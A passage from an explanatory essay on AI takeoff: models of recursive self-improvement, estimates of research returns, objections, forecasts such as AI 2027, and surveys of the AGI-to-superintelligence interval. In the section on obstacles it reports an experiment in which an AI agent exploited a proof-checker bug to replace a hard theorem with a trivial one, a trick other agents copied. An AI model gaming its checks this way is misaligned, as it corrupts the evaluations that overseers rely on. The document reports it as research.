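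The Yang-Mills proof also builds on human work, using techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal obstacle but was very complicated. He believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled labour held up the proof, and the machine's advantage is one of degree. Witten thinks the second half of the problem is probably far from a solution, and nobody has laid comparable groundwork for it.

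OpenAI had released ten other results in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People also get ideas from machines. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that in May one of the company's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company says the disproof has already inspired further work.

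None of these cases involves a concept that people have tried hard to learn and failed. However, the systems learned from human mathematics, so it would be surprising if their methods were completely foreign to mathematicians. A system that developed mathematics by itself, as AlphaZero developed its chess, would be a stricter test. AlphaZero could learn by playing itself because chess has fixed rules and clear results. A mathematical system could use Lean to check its proofs, but it would also need a way to judge which theorems were worth proving.

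### Tools, persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that biology doesn't set the limits of human ability. Like Boudry and colleagues, they point out that better technology and knowledge have let people do far more with much the same brains. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such technology, and object to comparing future machines with unaided human brains, since people will have AI tools too.

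This resembles Deutsch's reply that people can use whatever hardware an AGI uses, but it is a claim about performance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far outperform people when a task depends on fast calculation. In chess, for example, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

The Navier-Stokes episode gives them some support, because two mathematicians with AI tools had come close to the solution. But the 10,000 agents then finished it in 88 hours, and better tools would have helped the mathematicians mainly by doing more of their thinking. If people contribute less and less to such a partnership, its success is weak evidence of human ability.

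Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that in some fields chance limits how well anyone can perform, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Their examples were forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools.

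Persuasion poses the more serious challenge. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Debate champions and professional canvassers are trained people, but giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, since many people do it gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test, which measured whether an AI could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. The evidence therefore doesn't contradict their prediction as they worded it.

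Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for making the prediction looks weaker, though. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, no system could have been nearly three times as effective. Perhaps there is a limit only when someone asks people to harm themselves, but then Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain why it doesn't also apply to donations. An experiment in which people risked serious losses would test the prediction directly, but would be hard to run ethically.

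In forecasting, an AI system has for the first time won a Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on the website Metaculus in which entrants give probabilities for future events. The win is impressive, but it doesn't meet the prediction's terms either, because the questions aren't limited to geopolitics and most entrants aren't trained teams. When many people compete in one tournament, the winner is often a good forecaster who was also lucky. A program can also revise every forecast every day, which few people have time to do. A closer test would match AI systems against teams of experienced forecasters using simple software, over several hundred questions about elections, wars and treaties.

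## Whether a leap beyond human level is likely

People who expect AI to leap beyond human level can mean different things. They may mean a new kind of mind that could grasp ideas no human could. They may mean a sudden jump in capability, in which a single new design brings more progress than the whole decade before it. Or they may mean continuous but very fast growth, in which AI passes through every intermediate level but goes from the ability of one person to that of an entire research field within a year or two.

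If Deutsch's argument is sound, it rules out only the new kind of mind. A company might still jump or grow quickly to something like the 40,000 fast copies in the earlier example, which understood nothing that people couldn't. The likelihood of either depends mostly on how hard AI research is and how much of it machines can do.

### The self-improvement argument

In 1965, Good gave the classic argument for a leap. He reasoned that his ultraintelligent machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design even better ones, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

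In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that an intelligence explosion may not follow even if every machine is better than the one that designed it. The gains could shrink towards nothing if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress could also stall for lack of something that better design can't replace, such as computers to run experiments on.

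To fill this gap, the philosopher David Chalmers assumed in a 2010 paper on the singularity that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He used this premise to get from "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, to "AI++", one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

The argument depends heavily on the word "proportionate". Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the newest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, each machine still improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could block the argument. Nobody can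 rule them out just by thinking about the concept of intelligence, so researchers have tried to measure them.

### A model of the feedback

Intelligence is hard to measure, so economists usually model the efficiency of AI software instead. In a simple model, A = R<sup>r</sup>, where A is the capability of the software and R is the total research effort so far. The exponent r is the number of times A doubles each time R doubles. AI systems do all the research in this model, so R grows at a rate equal to A.

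Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. If r is 1, the next doubling requires twice as much work as the first, but the AI systems now work twice as fast, so it also takes six months. If r is 0.5, it requires four times as much work, so at that speed it takes a year. If r is 2, it requires only about 1.4 times as much work and takes a little over four months.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
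|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 9,000 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 511 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 months | 7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 15 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, but the pace changes gradually around that point. A thousandfold improvement takes seven years if r is 0.9 and three years if r is 1.2. If r is far below 1, progress nearly stops.

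When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. When r is 2, the formula puts all of them within 21 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and no real process can complete infinitely many doublings. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow such growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows at what level AI research would slow down.

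The model also leaves out the time it takes to build and test each new system. When r is 2, the thirtieth doubling would take about eleven minutes, and no company can train a large model that quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which recent models had neglected. Evidence against a mathematical singularity therefore isn't enough to rule out an intelligence explosion.

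### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast research effort in a field has grown with how fast its software has improved. If effort doubled every two years and software efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence for AI and argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems did all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Thomas Houlden, estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

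Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress about eight times as fast immediately, although they think the figure could be anywhere from two to 32. After that initial jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further or slows down. They hold the company's computing power constant and assume an upper limit on software efficiency, somewhere between 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> times that of the first fully automated researchers.

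With these assumptions, they put the probability of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Three years separated GPT-2, an early language model, from ChatGPT. Some of this acceleration would happen even if r were slightly below 1, because the initial speed-up comes from having 900 times as much thinking and would take a while to fade.

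The exact numbers are tentative, and the data behind r is poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the available measures of research effort and results very imperfect.

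*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises further doubts about the estimates of r. Its authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper points out that companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years the estimates cover, so some improvements credited to software may have depended on this extra power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train models with a lot of computing power but only small gains when they use a little. An estimate of r that includes such gains could be too high for a company whose computing power had stopped growing.

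Existing estimates of r also measure only how efficiently companies can train a model. The 2026 paper argues that they should include how efficiently companies can run it, since running models more efficiently lets companies run more AI researchers. The true value of r could therefore be higher or lower than these estimates.

Another uncertainty is whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough computers for a hundred experiments a week and acquires a million AI researchers. If they can choose experiments so well that they learn as much from one as they would have from ten, progress speeds up. If every idea still needs its own large experiment, most of the researchers will be waiting for a computer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that in the second case better software could cause an explosion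 only if past discoveries made new ones extremely easy, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one too. They also tried to find out which case applies to AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He thinks a brain is only one part of an intelligent system. A human child raised without other people wouldn't grow up to invent anything, because most human ability comes from language, tools and culture. A single clever machine would depend on these too, so making its "brain" slightly better wouldn't set off an explosion. Chollet added that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools, yet enormous growth in the number of scientists has brought only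 steady progress.

Brains matter as well as culture, because a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't become an engineer. AI systems can also learn from human culture, and many copies could form a research community of their own. Chollet's comparison with science is a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion. But discoveries in physics do little to increase the number of physicists, each of whom takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas better AI software can immediately increase the number and speed of AI systems doing research. We can therefore learn something from past science about how hard discoveries are, but much less about what happens when discoveries multiply the researchers.

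The philosopher David Thorstad published a more systematic criticism, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, in 2024. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

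AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, which a company can do very cheaply but only once. Another easy gain came from finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. They estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after a little over a year. This answers the objection for work that consists of thinking, but extra researchers would still have to share the equipment their experiments needed.

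Thorstad's point about modest gains also depends on the units. Chess ratings rise by a roughly constant amount each time computing power doubles, which looks like a poor return. But every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so the same improvement looks exponential when expressed as odds. Neither scale is the correct one for intelligence in general. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which chess ratings don't measure.

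Thorstad mainly opposes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. His arguments make that claim doubtful, but they do less to rule out a burst of growth that lasts a year or two and then fades, which Davidson and Houlden consider likely.

### Sudden jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, expects a more abrupt leap. In a 2013 paper he argued for an intelligence explosion that could last from years to seconds. Some of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar basic design, but humans have been to the Moon. A modest change in an AI system might likewise have enormous effects.

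Yudkowsky has also used the first nuclear reactor as an analogy. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a pile of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, so any reaction died out. When the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the average rose to about 1.0006 and the reaction began doubling every two minutes.

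*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI research. When it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and AI can advance quickly while the number is still below 1. Fermi's reactor crossed such a threshold without a jump in power. Its power started very low and passed through every level slowly enough for Fermi to switch the reactor off.

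In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for continuous progress. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform research, someone will probably build one that does the same thing slightly worse. Many companies are looking for anything that works, so they would use the slightly worse version first.

Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because their ancestors gained little from being slightly better at technology, so natural selection did little to improve that ability. Once the ability became useful to our own ancestors, it improved quickly. AI companies have wanted useful machines from the start, so they are less likely to have overlooked an easy and very large improvement.

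Christiano's "slow" take-off would still be fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty historical technology trends, including the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. For example, if the longest bridge had been getting 10 metres longer each year, a new bridge that beat the record by 1,000 metres would represent about a century of progress. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at once, and 53 others with smaller or less certain jumps.

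These counts show that large jumps happen, but they probably exaggerate how often, because the group chose many of the trends after people suggested them as likely examples. A jump in one measure may also matter little. One of the ten events was the 1858 launch of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, which lost its owners a great deal of money. Superintelligence requires an advantage in virtually every domain, and a jump in all of them at once would be much more unusual than a jump in one measure.

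The atomic bomb is a better precedent for Yudkowsky's view. It released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives because it relied on a different physical process. A comparable jump in AI would probably need an equally important new principle, and would be less likely to come from scaling up existing methods.

Christiano's argument doesn't imply that continuous progress is safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His two views are compatible, since people can lose control of continuous progress if it moves faster than they can respond.

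### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, of the AI testing organisation METR, and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no more computers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

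Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

- The return to research. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
- The effect of capability on research. This is how much one more point on the index increases the productivity of AI research, and it is the least certain of the three.

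Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is more than 1, so each point has to increase research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

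The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year if every stage of development counts. With that number, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Other corrections make that less likely. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has therefore grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

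Speeding up engineers doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, doing the other half four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. This may help explain why Anthropic, despite its staff's estimates, has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in one comparison, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but might soon.

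An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code run faster. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one step needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, and progress slows again until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI might become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Such a system wouldn't be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, although it might later discover methods that helped with all kinds of work.

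### Four routes and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues argue that self-improvement is only one of four ways from AGI to superintelligence, and that all four could happen together. The most predictable is to keep adding computing power and data. They calculate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, because hardware performance grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Ten more years of this would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They doubt that more computing power alone would keep making an individual system more intelligent, because brute-force search soon becomes infeasible and today's models stop benefiting from extra thinking time after a point.

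New designs could remove such limits, but nobody can predict them well. The researchers expect at least some design changes before AGI, such as systems that keep learning after their initial training.

The collective route doesn't require any individual system to be better than a person. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large companies need layers of managers who pass on only part of what they know. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to everyone. The researchers don't know how much a group of near-identical systems would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from having members with different skills.

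The fourth route, self-improvement, is also broader than AI systems rewriting their own code. They can produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems to use. They can also divide up work and use the resources they save to support more specialists. People made most of their recent progress by building on what earlier generations left them, such as books, and by dividing up work, while their genes hardly changed.

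Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow progress or stop it, and treat the importance of each as an open question.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human writing runs out, perhaps this decade | Simulations, practice and AI-generated data |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | More efficient systems and income from AI |
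| Current designs | Large neural networks stop short of AGI | New designs, perhaps with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form new concepts | Learning directly from the world, or working in groups |
| Evaluation | Nobody can tell whether a superhuman system has improved | AI-designed tests and open-ended scientific goals |
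| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and countries |

Self-improvement needs reliable tests at every step, and people can't easily write tests for abilities beyond their own. In one 2026 experiment, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult theorems at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents reported it and organised a boycott. A company that trained its next model on those results would have rewarded cheating and counted it as progress in mathematics.

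### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier matters most for whether superintelligence would be more than faster and more numerous human-level thinking. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, suggests that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts. In his view, something that experiences the world has to connect symbols with physical reality first. Current models learn from text in which people have already done this, so they might become extremely good at combining human concepts without ever adding new ones.

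The authors illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concepts of gravity and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person of that period could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, many new instruments and the work of thousands of researchers. A fairer test would let the machine make observations and build on its own results, as those researchers did. Hassabis has proposed a test closer to this, asking whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that no system could.

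AlphaZero is some evidence against the barrier, since grandmasters learned new ideas from it even though it had never studied human games. But its programmers gave it the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to work out which features of a messy world needed concepts. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding something new within an existing framework, as AlphaGo did with its move against Lee Sedol, and creating a new framework, as physicists did with quantum theory. They think AI's achievements so far are mostly of the first kind.

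Lerchner's hypothesis resembles Deutsch's view that current AI systems don't create explanations. But Deutsch thinks the right program could create them on any computer, while Lerchner thinks no program could without an experiencing agent. If Lerchner is right, a machine might need to learn through its own contact with the physical world, and its progress would then depend on the speed of experiments.

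Even then, the barrier might limit only individual systems, because a large enough group of copies could still outperform a research field on any problem that didn't require a new concept.

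## How long researchers expect between AGI and superintelligence

Most published forecasts date either AGI or superintelligence, but not both. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at the NDTV World Summit that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, a prediction that includes no date for AGI. CBS News reported in September that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively, a forecast about AGI alone.

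Large surveys also mostly ask when AGI will arrive. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

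Forecasts of the time between AGI and superintelligence are more useful when the same people considered both. Subtracting one group's date from another's doesn't give a meaningful interval. For example, Turner's date for superintelligence is more than 20 years earlier than the Institute's median date for AGI.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain this interval in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that in March 2027 a company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They then estimate how long each later step would take if people did all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, and how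 much AI would speed up that research.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

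By the median dates, the second step takes four months and covers research that would take humans 19 years, an average speed-up of about 57 times. In this way, more than a century of human research is done in about 13 months.

The human-only times are largely guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their 80 per cent range for when ASI arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so "about a year" is the middle of a very wide forecast. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

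The story is faster than the forecast, with ASI arriving in December 2027. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that making the story's take-off twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

The forecast's interval starts with a superhuman coder rather than AGI, since such a coder might be poor at everything except programming. If AGI arrives at the same time as the superhuman AI researcher, the forecast implies nine months between AGI and ASI.

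### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this method with a three-stage simulation, which the researchers run many times with different assumptions.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the researchers started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task that AI systems can complete with a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The researchers extrapolated the growth of this time horizon to the length they guessed an automated coder would require. They also allowed for slower growth in computing power, which would delay the automated coder, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward.

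The result depends heavily on whether the time horizon keeps growing at a steady rate or accelerates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the parameter controlling this acceleration, one of the model's 33, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and stops at the automation of AI research, so it doesn't estimate the interval to ASI.

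In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes the start of the interval somewhat more certain, but not its length.

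During the second stage, AI learns to choose research well. An automated coder can program any experiment quickly, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the researchers call research taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and people are no longer needed for AI research. The stage goes faster if the automated coder already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, and if a shortage of computers for experiments doesn't slow the work.

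In the final stage, AI systems do all the research on their successors. With better taste, they make more progress per experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the December 2025 model's median case, the second effect is stronger. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last, so ten doublings would take about 13 years if the first took six months. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. More computing power also speeds up this stage, so ASI can arrive within a few years even if the doublings would otherwise get longer.

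The model mainly tracks skill at AI research. To estimate when ASI arrives, the researchers have to convert this skill into ability at everything else, and they describe the conversion as very rough. An AI could be brilliant at designing AI and still be a mediocre lawyer, so the end of the interval is the least certain part.

They define ASI as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, "virtually all" means 95 per cent of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. For the earlier milestone of a superintelligent AI researcher, they measure distance in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median, that AI has to be nine above. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would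 be that far above the median. Nobody knows what a researcher at that level could do, so the definition puts an exact number on an ability that is poorly understood.

With Lifland's assumptions, the December model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from the automated coder to ASI in under a year and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in under three years. His own estimates were 30 and 60 per cent. They were higher mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

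Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model's forecast of take-off speed less than its date for the automated coder, and that he didn't expect much evidence about take-off in the following year. In August 2026 the team updated the model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This made the forecast take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the team, adjusted his results by hand: in some simulations he capped the time from the automated coder to an AI as good as the top experts at two, five or ten years, and in a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months.

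The team also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the interval could be much longer without showing that the model was wrong.

### Surveys and Metaculus

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about a similar interval since 2016. The interval starts with "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts (2022) defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. The medians were the same in 2023. In 2016, they were 10 and 50 per cent.

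Linear interpolation between the two recent answers reaches 50 per cent after about 24 years, although AI Impacts didn't ask for that number. This is far longer than the AI 2027 interval, even though the survey starts from a much higher level of capability. Some of the looser definitions would already count machines that beat human workers at every task as superintelligent. Under those definitions, the researchers were estimating the time from a modest superintelligence to a very strong one.

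The median respondent in 2022 also gave an 80 per cent chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example tenfold, within those 30 years, compared with a 60 per cent chance of vastly better machines. Many researchers therefore seem to think that machines could transform technology without being vastly better than people, perhaps because there would be so many of them.

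Wording has a large effect on such answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task, but 2116 when it was about the full automation of all occupations. Yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, companies could also automate every occupation. This 69-year inconsistency is much larger than most estimates of the interval between AGI and superintelligence.

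*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the interval between AGI and superintelligence. The bar for weak AGI is low. A system has to pass a conversation test, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. A superintelligent AI has to match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including sport, although it may design specialised machines to do so.

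casens, a user of the site, wrote the question. The median answer was 42 months in November 2024 and 30 months in July 2025. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 33 months from 332 forecasters, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from 9 to 135 months. In July the forecasters had also given a 12 per cent chance that the interval would last more than 50 years.

These answers don't fit well with others on the same site. In late October 2025 the median date was September 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for the first "general AI system", a stricter form of AGI. Adding 33 months to the first date puts superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before general AI. But a machine that could do any human task as well as the best humans would already be a general AI. Different numbers of forecasters answered each question, and medians don't have to add up exactly, but a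 three-year contradiction suggests few forecasters compared the definitions. By July 2026 the forecasters had moved the two dates to August 2028 and October 2032, which are still more than four years apart.

The table includes forecasts with only one date for comparison.

| Who | Starting milestone | End milestone | Interval | Method | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median about 1 year, 80% range 3 months to over 70 years | Human research time divided by AI speed-up | April 2025 |
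| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 | Simulation adjusted by judgement | December 2025 |
| AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task | Vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Survey | 2022, same answers in 2023 |
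| Metaculus | Weak AGI | As good as the best humans at any task | Median 33 months | Combined forecasts | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions | Median 22 months | Combined forecasts | October 2025 |
| Genewein and colleagues | About as intelligent as a median person | Better than tens of thousands of experts, in a tenth of the time | None | Extrapolation of computing power | 2026 |
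| Turner, at the NDTV summit | None | Superintelligence | None, dates superintelligence only | Personal judgement | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, in CBS News | None | Superintelligence | None, dates superintelligence only | Scenario | September 2026 |
| Sandkühler and colleagues | Better than humans at every task | None | None, dates AGI only | Survey | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | None | None, dates AGI only | Expert panel | 2026 |
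| METR | 99% automation of AI research | None | None, dates the automation of AI research only | Simple model | February 2026 |

### Extrapolating computing power

Genewein and colleagues examine what could happen after AGI, whenever it arrives, so they give no dates for AGI or ASI. Instead, they extrapolate the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which would make it a thousand times larger in three years.

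The growth rate could be quite different. They cite another estimate in which algorithms become six times as efficient each year, rather than three times, and effective compute would grow more than twentyfold a year. If spending stopped growing, they would still expect the computing cost of running today's AI systems to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

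The extrapolation doesn't show how intelligent the systems will be, because nobody knows how more computing power will translate into ability. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, then tenfold annual growth in compute brings one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between. To estimate the time between AGI and superintelligence from their growth rate, we have to make an assumption about how ability depends on compute.

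### How the definition sets the interval

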